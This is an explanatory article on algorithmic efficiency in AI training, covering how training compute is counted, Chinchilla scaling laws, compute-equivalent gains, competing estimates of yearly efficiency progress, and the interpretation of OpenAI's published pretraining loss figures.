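# Algorithmic efficiency in AI training: how much compute better methods could save, and why developers look for the savings

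## Training compute and what counts as a saving

Algorithmic efficiency in AI training describes how much computation a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. It improves when researchers find a better network design, a better way of adjusting the network during training or better training text, so that the same result takes fewer arithmetic operations. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) name algorithmic efficiency and growing computing budgets as the two forces behind the past decade of progress in AI. Estimates of its pace are rough, though Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that the compute needed for a fixed result falls several-fold a year. Many disagreements about such figures arise because people count different things.

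### What training does, and how to count it

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training begins with random parameters. The computer runs a batch of text through the network (the forward pass) and compares the probabilities with the tokens that actually came next. It then works back through the network to find how much each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats the process with the next batch. The loss is the average error, measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A loss of 2 means that the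 correct token typically got a probability of about 14%.

This first stage, on a large general corpus, is called pretraining. Post-training follows, with fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards for its attempts at tasks. The formulas below describe pretraining. The recipe is everything a developer chooses for training, including the architecture, the data and the optimizer (the rule for updating the parameters).

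Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, in FLOP (floating-point operations). In a dense network, where every parameter acts on every token, the forward pass takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter per token. That makes 2 FLOP, although, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* points out, some profiling software counts the pair as one. The backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, another 4. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, then:

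C ≈ 6 × N × D

This shortcut leaves out, among other things, the attention step, in which the network compares tokens with one another. The compute for that step grows with the square of the text's length, but the omission is usually small. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added up the operations layer by layer for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times the shortcut's answer. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, so N has to mean the parameters active for one token, according to Epoch AI's guide *Estimation*.

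Converting FLOP to money requires the chip's peak speed, the share of that peak the run achieves (its utilization), and the price of a chip-hour. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) calculates the cost for a model with 4 billion parameters and 320 billion training tokens, which takes about 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP to train. An Nvidia A100 chip peaks at 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 40% utilization it performs roughly 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP an hour, so the run takes about 17,000 chip-hours and costs about $26,000 at $1.50 per chip-hour. That is $34,000 per 10^22 FLOP.

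The price of the same amount of computation can vary a good deal. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a run on the same type of chip that took 250,000 chip-hours and 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP and cost €500,000, at €2 per chip-hour. That is about €88,000 per 10^22 FLOP, mostly because average utilization was 21%. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used newer GH200 chips to train a model of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, which is about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP by the shortcut. The run cost around $35,000 at $1.75 an hour, or $15,000 per 10^22 FLOP. The most expensive of these FLOP cost more than five times as much as the cheapest, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the training recipes.

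Developers publish chip-hours more readily than operation counts, and some publish neither, so outsiders often estimate the number of operations from chip time. For OpenAI's image model ImageGPT, Epoch AI multiplied 2,500 chip-days by the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilization of 30% to get 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Even the estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident" could be off by a factor of three in either direction, which makes any rate of progress calculated from them uncertain too.

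### The scaling law and the best split

A developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models to find out which is better, and fitted the final losses with a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because no model can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the penalty for using a finite network, which cannot represent every regularity in the text. The third is the penalty for training on a limited sample for a limited number of steps. The exponents α and β determine how fast each penalty shrinks.

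The published constants were slightly off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 of the data points off a figure in the original paper and refitted them. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and that the constants as printed implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, at odds with the 20 or so that the DeepMind team's other two methods recommended. Their corrected version, which does give about 20, is

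L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The formula shows why a fixed compute budget has a best split between model size and training text. Since 6ND is fixed, 1% more text means a model about 1% smaller. The extra text lowers the third term by 0.366%, and the smaller model raises the second by 0.348%. As long as the third term is much larger than the second, this change lowers the loss. Each further step helps less, because the third term shrinks while the second grows. The best split is where the decrease in the third term equals the increase in the second.

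Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The corrected formula gives it a model penalty of 0.050 and a data penalty of 0.132, so moving a little compute from size to text would have lowered the data penalty by almost three times as much as it raised the model penalty. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla on about the same compute, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives Chinchilla nearly balanced penalties of 0.082 and 0.075, and a predicted loss of 1.97, compared with 2.00 for Gopher. Although that difference is small, Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a test of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. Chinchilla also had a better optimizer, so the improvement may not come entirely from the new balance of size and data, and the comparison rests on one pair of large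 runs.

Because α and β are nearly equal, the best model size and the best amount of text both grow roughly as the square root of compute. With a hundred times the compute, the best model is ten times larger and trains on ten times as much text. It is less certain how far this holds. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds systematic biases in another of the three original fitting methods. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that more flexible curves fit the DeepMind data better than the formula does, though they lead to similar splits between model size and text. *Skaling* (2026) raises a more serious doubt. On its data, the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls as compute grows, and at 2 × 10^25 FLOP the Chinchilla formula gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while the rival fits give 20 to 40. Anyone who measures a new recipe against an "optimal" old one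 at that scale has to choose which fit to use for the optimum.

With the split at its best for every budget, the two penalties merge into one, and the law needs only compute:

L = E + a/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β)

On the DeepMind data γ is about 0.178, so halving the reducible loss (everything above E) takes about 50 times the compute. The exponent depends heavily on the setting. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) derives a value of one sixth from theory and finds that it fits the Chinchilla data. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) gets 0.110 on a filtered web corpus, and Gundlach and colleagues get 0.093 with small models, different text and a different tokenizer. At 0.093, the same halving would take about 1,700 times the compute.

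The value of E is also uncertain, because it is not observed directly but estimated from the fit, as the level towards which the curve seems to flatten. Gundlach and colleagues list published values from 1.68 to 2.01 on various web corpora and use 1.9 themselves. Besiroglu and colleagues give their estimate a standard error of 0.03, which is nearly a fifth of Chinchilla's reducible loss of about 0.16. The closer a model's loss gets to E, the more any estimate of the remaining reducible loss depends on the fitted value of E.

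### Compute-equivalent gain

Gundlach and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain of a new training recipe as a function f(C), such that the new recipe with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old recipe with compute C. If f(C) is 4, the new recipe needs a quarter of the compute to match the old one. Earlier work mostly treated the gain as a single number, but a function lets it vary with C, which matters for nearly everything that follows.

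A training run's effective compute is the compute that a fixed reference recipe would have needed to get the same result. It equals the run's actual training compute multiplied by its recipe's gain over the reference recipe. For example, a run of 10^24 FLOP with a gain of 4 has an effective compute of 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

On a graph of reducible loss against compute, with both axes logarithmic, each recipe is a straight line sloping down, and the horizontal distance between two lines shows the gain. The distance is constant if the lines are parallel, but if the new line is steeper, it grows with compute and the gain is scale-dependent. For two power laws with exponents γ_old and γ_new, the gain f(C) is proportional to C^(1 − γ_old/γ_new).

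In this example, an old recipe has a reducible loss of 100/C^0.10, and there are two candidates to replace it. One keeps the exponent but has a slightly lower coefficient, giving 93.3/C^0.10. The other has a steeper curve, 209/C^0.12. The numbers are invented to give round results.

| New recipe | Compute with the old recipe | Compute with the new recipe for equal loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93.3/C^0.10 (parallel) | 10^22 | 5 × 10^21 | 2 |
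| 93.3/C^0.10 (parallel) | 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | 2 |
| 209/C^0.12 (steeper) | 10^22 | 10^21 | 10 |
| 209/C^0.12 (steeper) | 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 32 |

In the parallel case, the new recipe's reducible loss is only 7% lower, but the curve is so flat that the old recipe needs twice the compute to match it. The steeper recipe is worse than the old one below 10^16 FLOP and better above it. At 10^18 FLOP, a plausible size for a cheap experiment, its gain is 2.2, so a researcher who tested both new recipes there would judge them about equally good.

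A changing slope also makes the gain at 10^25 FLOP ambiguous. The new recipe can match an old run of 10^25 FLOP with 32 times less compute, but the old recipe would need 63 times more compute to match a new run of 10^25 FLOP. The second figure gives the new run's effective compute, 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP. The two figures are equal when the lines are parallel. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* warns that discussions often conflate them.

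Both cases occur in practice. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM and fitted exponents of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer's gain was 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 at the harder target of 2.5. Removing several refinements made after 2017 lowered the Transformer's exponent only to 0.089. By the rule above, a gap that small raises the gain by only about a third for every thousandfold increase in compute, so treating the refinements as a parallel shift introduces little error. All of these models were very small, with under 30 million parameters.

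For *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), researchers compared three architectures by training each at seven sizes and with five ratios of text to parameters, fitting the scaling law to each, and comparing the fitted curves at equal FLOP. For such a test to be fair, both recipes need equally good settings, or the gain partly measures how much effort went into tuning. They also need the same text and the same tokens, because losses on different corpora aren't comparable. This makes the gain from better training data hard to measure. It has to be measured on a common test, and the result depends on which test and target score are chosen. In image recognition, according to *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, the choice of target alone can change the estimated halving time for compute needs by a factor of ten. If the old recipe stops improving before it reaches the target, no amount of compute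 is enough for it to catch up, so the gain has no finite value.

### FLOP, time and money

The cost of a training run is the number of FLOP, divided by the speed the chips actually achieve, times the price of chip time. A compute-equivalent gain reduces the number of FLOP needed to reach a given loss. Getting more FLOP per second out of the same chips or finding cheaper chips also saves money, but doesn't change that number.

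FlashAttention, widely used software for the attention step, is a good test of the distinction. Comparing every token with every other produces a large table. Ordinary software writes that table to the chip's main memory and reads it back, which leaves the arithmetic units idle much of the time. *FlashAttention* (2022) describes a method that gets exactly the same result by working through the table in tiles small enough for the fast memory on the chip itself, without ever writing out the whole table. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) puts the typical speed-up of attention at two to three times, with arithmetic that still grows as the square of the text's length. The number of operations even rises a little, because the backward pass has to recompute what the method did not store, but the usual count leaves out recomputation. The gain f(C) is therefore 1. A developer who has rented chips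 for a fixed three months will still end up with a better model, because the chips can perform more FLOP in that time.

A method can also save FLOP without lowering the developer's bill. *FlashAttention* describes methods that approximate attention with far fewer operations, many of which run no faster in practice because memory traffic is the bottleneck.

Faster execution can save only a limited amount of compute time, while reducing the number of FLOP has no obvious limit. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites a utilization of 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1, so perfect engineering on the same chips could have sped up that run by at most about two and a half times. In a breakdown of what drove the growth of training compute, Epoch AI found only a slight upward trend in utilization among 22 models, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pretraining on Nvidia's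 recent B300 chips. Using lower-precision numbers also mostly counts as faster execution, because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers and Epoch AI doesn't adjust its counts for the format.

Reducing the compute needed to run the finished model is another separate saving, and it can conflict with saving training compute. Producing a token takes only a forward pass, about 2 FLOP per parameter, so smaller models need less compute to run. Chinchilla improved on Gopher and also needed only a quarter of the compute to run. But the best split between model size and training data minimises training loss for a given training budget and ignores all later use of the model. This is why, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, developers deliberately train small models on far more text than the rule recommends. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model half Chinchilla's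 size would need about 3.6 trillion tokens and some 30% more training compute to reach the same loss. That is a compute-equivalent gain of about 0.77, which means training is less efficient, but the model would use half as much compute for each token it produced.

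## How fast the compute needed for a fixed result has fallen

A compute-equivalent gain compares two recipes. Researchers turn it into a rate by using the recipes' dates to estimate how much less training compute a fixed result takes each year. Their estimates have risen from less than twofold a year in an early, widely cited study to between sixfold and sixtyfold in recent ones. Some of that rise may be real, but the studies also differ in what they count as the result, which models they compare and whether they include post-training.

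### The main estimates

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) counts the operations needed to train later networks to the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a fall of about 1.7-fold a year. The researchers knew both the target and the compute, which leaves little room for statistical error. But AlexNet's accuracy had become easy to reach long before 2019, and the savings may differ for harder targets.

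Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) also used ImageNet in *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision*, but they fitted a formula to the published results of many networks, so that every level of accuracy contributed to the estimate. They found that compute needs halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied a similar method to over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that compute needs halved about every eight months, a fall of roughly 3× a year. The 95% interval was about 5 to 14 months, or a fall of between 5.3× and 1.8× a year.

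These three studies each measured one narrow skill. Broader benchmarks existed, but models tend to reach the top of a benchmark within a year or two, which is too soon to measure a trend. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as its capability passes the benchmark's difficulty, and solved for the capabilities and difficulties that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models. Two models can then be compared even if nobody ran them on the same test. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Ho and colleagues combined the scale with estimates of training compute and found that the compute needed for a given capability fell about 6× a year, with a range of 1× to 50×.

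A month later, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025). He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on the Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks run by the firm Artificial Analysis. For each of several capability levels, he measured how fast the least compute used to train a model at that level had fallen. The mean of those rates, with weights he chose by judgement, was about 60× a year, and the median was 16×. He expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

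Anson Ho, first author on both the 2024 and 2025 papers, reviewed the literature in a 2026 survey for Epoch AI. The pretraining estimates he collected range from about 1.1× to 300× a year, including their error bars. His own best guess, which also covers post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He adds that this guess might change from day to day.

| Estimate | What it rests on | Fall in compute per year | Interval per year |
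|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | none |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet results | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Over 200 language-model evaluations, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.8× to 5.3× |
| Ho and colleagues | 179 models on 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI (Scher) | Cheapest model at each capability level, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) to 60× (weighted mean) | 2× to 200× (forecast for the next year) |
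| Epoch AI (Ho's survey) | Judgement from the literature | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The yearly figures in the first three rows are converted from the total fall or the halving time. Some of the intervals come from the statistics of a fit, while the last two are one person's judgement of what could be true. Still, every interval includes a rate of about 3× a year, so the higher rates further down the table are weak evidence that progress has sped up.

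### Lines through the cheapest models

Scher's method, which Ho calls "lines on a graph", makes few assumptions. The researcher picks a capability level and finds each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The researcher then plots compute against release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the rate at which the compute needed has fallen.

Few models set such records, and their compute is often a guess. As an invented example, suppose one model reached some capability level with 10^25 FLOP and another reached it a year later with 10^24. The line through these points falls 10× a year. If each compute figure could be off by a factor of three in either direction, as with the estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident", the true fall could be anywhere between 1.1× and 90×. A longer series averages out some of this error, but many capability levels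 have only a few points. Ho found lines in the literature with slopes of 30,000× a year, and one of 5^12, or more than 200 million. He sets these aside as obvious outliers and uses the median, though he says they undermine his trust in the approach.

Scher's data have a milder form of the same problem. As a comment under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* points out, the best reason to doubt the method is that its results vary widely and are sensitive to choices that shouldn't matter much. To test whether two large models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove his results, Scher removed one frontier model at a time and recalculated. Llama mattered at only one level, and even there another model had more influence. Grok 3 was influential, but without it the slope at its level was still 3.5 orders of magnitude a year. That answers the objection about Grok 3, but it is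 hard to believe that better training methods cut the compute needed 3,000-fold in a year.

Gaps between models also bias the estimate. Scher counts a model at a level if it reaches or exceeds that level. The first model past a threshold may land well above it, when a smaller model trained with the same methods would have been enough. The line then starts too high, and part of its later fall reflects smaller models filling the gap rather than better methods.

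### Fitted models

The alternative is to write down a formula that relates compute, capability and time, and fit it to every model at once. Ho and colleagues used a simple one:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises when a developer enlarges the training run without changing the recipe, and b measures the quality of the recipe. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

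The estimate of k, the rise in capability per unit of the natural log of compute, comes from comparing models that share a recipe and differ in size, so that better recipes don't affect it. Only three families had enough data: Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so tenfold more compute adds about 0.39 to capability. Among the models at the frontier of capability, b, the part of capability that doesn't depend on compute, rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

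The estimated rate depends heavily on k, which measures how much capability additional compute adds. If k is low, better recipes must have produced most of the observed improvement, so the estimated rate is higher. The LLaMA and LLaMA 2 families give k of 0.18 and 0.20 and rates of 5× and 4× a year. LLaMA 3.1 gives k of 0.12 and a rate of 20×, with an interval of 7× to 50×. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. Whether the estimate is in line with the older literature or several times higher therefore depends on the slope through four models from one company.

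The formula also uses the same k for every recipe, which means each improvement can only shift the scaling curve in parallel, and no gains can depend on scale. Ho and colleagues say they didn't have the data to test this assumption.

Parker Whitfill, an economist, raised a different objection, which Ho reports in his survey and calls potentially devastating. An earlier paper of Ho's had assumed that recipe quality depends only on the date, so that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. In reality some have better methods than others, and the quality of their methods may be related to the size of their budgets. If the developers with the most compute also have the best recipes, the fit will count the benefit of better recipes as a benefit of compute, and so overstate the value of compute and understate progress in recipes. If developers with small budgets have the better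 recipes, because they have to economise, the fit will understate the value of compute and overstate progress in recipes. Ho says the bias could be large in either direction, and that actual growth might be as much as nine times slower than his paper had estimated. Estimating k within single model families, as the Rosetta Stone paper does, removes much of this problem but leaves only a few models to use.

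Both methods now usually measure capability with benchmarks, and developers train with benchmarks in mind. A model tuned for a test reaches a given score with less compute without being as good at other tasks, so the estimated rate is too high. Ho thinks this justifies only slightly more doubt, since models generalise to some extent beyond what the benchmarks cover.

His survey includes one comparison that avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores much higher on MMLU, the exam benchmark on which Chinchilla beat Gopher. Ho used the relation between compute and MMLU scores in OpenAI's non-reasoning models to estimate how much extra compute the higher score was worth, and got an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year. Because the two runs used about the same compute, this estimate requires less extrapolation.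 However, it relies on one pair of models and one benchmark, which developers had known for years by 2025.

### Retraining the old recipes

A cleaner approach is to rebuild the training recipes of past years and run them side by side, so the compute is known and the testing conditions are equal. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public model recipe and a public text corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. Since losses on different corpora aren't comparable, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, better data cut the compute needed 12.0-fold and better models cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9× a year.

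Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues with the LSTM and the Transformer lead to a similar figure. According to Ho's survey, their results work out to 2.23× a year at 10^23 FLOP. That number depends on extrapolating five orders of magnitude from runs of at most 10^18 FLOP.

Progress has been faster in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed loss on fixed hardware as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements made the run 33 times faster. The contest began in May 2024, so the speedup is very roughly sixfold a year. Unlike the other figures, this one measures time, so it includes gains from software that runs the same operations faster. The contestants also tune every setting for one small model and one target, which is impractical for a developer preparing a single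 huge run.

The best-controlled comparisons of complete training recipes give about 2× a year, while studies of released models mostly give between 3× and 60×. The low figure comes from small models and leaves out post-training, where much of the recent progress took place. The high figures include post-training but rely on outsiders' estimates of compute and on tests that developers could train for. Ho's interval of 2× to 50× covers nearly all of these results, and its lower half has better experimental support.

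### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher's rate measures catch-up progress, which is the fall in compute needed to reach a capability that some earlier model already had. Frontier progress is how much less compute the best new models used than an older recipe would have needed to match them. This is harder to measure because no older model matched them, so researchers have to extend the old recipe's scaling curve beyond its last real data point.

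Catch-up is likely to be faster for several reasons. The first developer to reach a capability usually wants the strongest possible model by a certain date and doesn't try to minimize the compute used to reach that level. Later developers know the level is attainable and often know roughly how to reach it. They can skip the approaches that failed, aim their training data at known tests and train on the leader's outputs. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, seemed to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months and with less training compute.

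Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a fixed result fell 6× a year (range 1× to 50×) among models that led in capability when they came out, and about 9× a year (range 3× to 40×) among models with the best recipes at any size. The difference is in the expected direction, but the ranges overlap almost completely.

Scale-dependent gains have the opposite effect, because a developer with a small budget who copies a recipe with a steeper scaling curve benefits less from it than the leader did. Catch-up is therefore not necessarily faster, and which effect is stronger depends on the kind of improvement.

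The catch-up rate is the one to use for estimating when a dangerous capability will be within reach of a small laboratory. A forecast of how much better a leading developer's next model will be at the same budget needs the frontier rate instead, because using 60× a year would probably lead to a large overestimate.

### Does the teacher's compute count?

Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of another, usually larger one, shows how much an estimate can depend on which compute is counted. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, learned from a language model called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the compute used to train BERT, not counting BERT's own training.

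Counting only the training of the student, DistilBERT, the saving is about 33-fold. Strictly, the saving is smaller, because an ordinary model with 97% of BERT's capabilities would also have taken less compute to train than BERT. Including the teacher's training brings the total to 103% of BERT's compute, so there is no saving. If the teacher's compute were divided among ten students that each took as little compute to train as DistilBERT, each would account for 13% of BERT's compute (10% for its share of the teacher and 3% for its own training), a saving of nearly eightfold.

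Running the teacher also takes compute. Writing a token takes 2 FLOP per teacher parameter, and training on it takes 6 FLOP per student parameter, so a teacher with 30 times the student's parameters needs ten times as much compute to write all of the training text as the student needs to train on it. A developer who reuses the text for later models spreads that compute across them too.

Measures of catch-up progress can reasonably leave out the compute used to train the teacher model, because a follower who can buy or download the teacher's outputs doesn't need to train it again. But a frontier developer has no stronger model to learn from unless it trained one itself and kept it private, in which case it used compute to train the teacher as well. A rate meant to show how efficiently anyone could build a capability from nothing has to include the teacher's training compute, and DistilBERT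 was not an advance by that measure.

Ho and colleagues avoided the choice by dropping distilled models from their analysis of algorithmic progress. This works only to the extent that developers disclose what they trained on. Ho notes in his survey that some studies tried to exclude both distilled models and synthetic text and still found extremely fast progress. So distillation probably doesn't fully explain the high estimates, unless much of it went undisclosed.

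### OpenAI's loss figures

All of these estimates were made without the numbers developers use to track pretraining. That changed in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of the company's base models (the models as they are after pretraining) in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on this measure, and not pass each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

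The test text is held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. Log-perplexity on this text is about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model, the one that began to produce new results in mathematics. This means that GPT-3.5 typically gives the correct token a probability of 37%, compared with 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the later model.

METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities of AI systems, analysed the figures on 24 November. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data on 13 models, leaving out an unreleased internal model that OpenAI had also plotted. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

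It would be a mistake to read this as a sevenfold acceleration in algorithmic progress. With f for the compute-equivalent gain over a fixed reference recipe, and treating that gain as a parallel shift, the scaling law becomes

L = E + a/(C × f)^γ

The loss depends on effective compute, C × f, where C is the training compute and f is the efficiency of the training method. Multiplying either by ten lowers the loss by the same amount. GPT-4.5, which was larger than its predecessors, had a log-perplexity of 0.876, well below those of the models around it, but that number alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from size.

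Even the growth of the product is uncertain, because it depends on E. OpenAI says that it doesn't know the floor for this text, and that near it, smaller drops in loss will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. As an illustration, take the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 with two invented floors, and with the exponents that the DeepMind data (0.178) and Gundlach and colleagues (0.093) gave for other kinds of text:

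| Assumed floor E | Growth in effective compute if γ = 0.178 | Growth in effective compute if γ = 0.093 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5× | 21× |
| 0.5 | 13× | 130× |

The same two published values are therefore consistent with anything from a 5-fold to a 130-fold increase in effective compute, from larger training runs and better training methods combined.

That division requires each model's training compute. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka asks for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Models that share a recipe would lie along one falling curve, and any other model's horizontal distance from that curve would show its compute-equivalent gain. A developer could measure the same gain by training an old recipe and a new one at several moderate compute budgets, using the same budgets for both.

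A little of this information has become public. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) with Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, he also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, many of them far less. An upper bound on most of one year's models can't show how fast the compute needed for a fixed result has fallen, but it does limit how much of their quality could have come from the scale of training.

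The bend in OpenAI's curve may not be real. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Mowshowitz doubts it but thinks it possible, and adds that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out text is small. He also mentions a concern about the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Log-perplexity is an average per token. If a new tokenizer cuts the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, and log-perplexity rises even if the model is just as good. Without a correction, such a change could hide progress around 2024 and make the early part of the curve too flat. It couldn't produce the steep fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests reporting bits per byte, which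 removes most of the problem by dividing the total error by the length of the raw text.

The choice of test text can also skew the measurement. A developer who adds more code to the training data will get better predictions of code, whether or not the model improves at anything else. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem for GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose loss on code is a poor measure of their general ability because of what they were trained on.

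The early slope is also slow for a simpler reason: a line through these models averages one large drop with a long plateau. Most of the fall before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After that, GPT-4o and o1 both had about 0.904 and o3 had 0.902, according to IT之家's account of Kaplan's post. These similar values suggest that OpenAI kept building on much the same base.

Capability rose quickly during that plateau. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o3 at its high setting scores 2.51. At their average value of k, closing that gap with compute alone would take about 80 times as much. The difference arose after pretraining, mainly from the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length, which takes compute of its own and makes each answer more expensive. These gains don't show up in loss on held-out text, but they count as better recipes in the benchmark-based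 estimates. This is probably one reason those estimates found such rapid progress in years when OpenAI's loss curve was nearly flat.

The plateau also affects how to interpret the fall that followed. In a comment on METR's analysis, the pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) argues that public information already explains most of the bend. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had saved up and then used chips it already had for a quick series of larger runs. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, only that any other explanation has to be more convincing. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, crediting the steep fall mostly to long-term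 investment in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation.

If that is right, the slope since February 2026 mostly reflects how fast OpenAI worked through a backlog, and there is little reason to expect it to last. The average over the whole period would then be a safer guide to the underlying pace. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the model at 0.76 in 2026, log-perplexity fell by about 0.06 a year, which is nearly three times the early slope and well under half the recent one.

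## What produced the past savings

There are three main explanations for the fall in compute needs. Researchers may have found many small inventions that each saved a little. A few large changes may account for most of the savings, with a benefit that grew as developers used more compute. Or the training data may have improved so much that other changes to the training method hardly mattered. Extending the past rate into the future makes most sense if many small inventions produced it, because researchers could plausibly keep finding more of them but could not repeat a one-off change.

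### Many small inventions

The eight-month halving time that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated amounts to a 22,000-fold saving between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the inventions behind it. They used a kind of test called an ablation, undoing one improvement at a time in a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

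The largest gain, 1.87×, came from applying normalization before each block of the network instead of after it. Normalization keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. The AdamW optimizer gave a gain of 1.67× over the simplest update rule. Rotary encoding, which represents each token's position in the text, gave 1.44×, and a newer activation function gave 1.17×. Different schedules for update size changed the result by less than 5%.

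Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the LSTM, predicts that the modern Transformer needs 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues compared the two directly and found only a 7.9-fold saving. For the refinements made after 2017, the predicted saving was 3.55-fold and the measured saving was 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the predictions were too high because the parts of a recipe suit one another. Similarly, a Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so a test that swapped the engines would overstate the modern engine's advantage.

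The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The figures of 7.9 and 1.33 come from fitted scaling curves, while the individual training runs give 5.9 and 2.7. If 2.7 is right, the refinements fall only a little short of the prediction.

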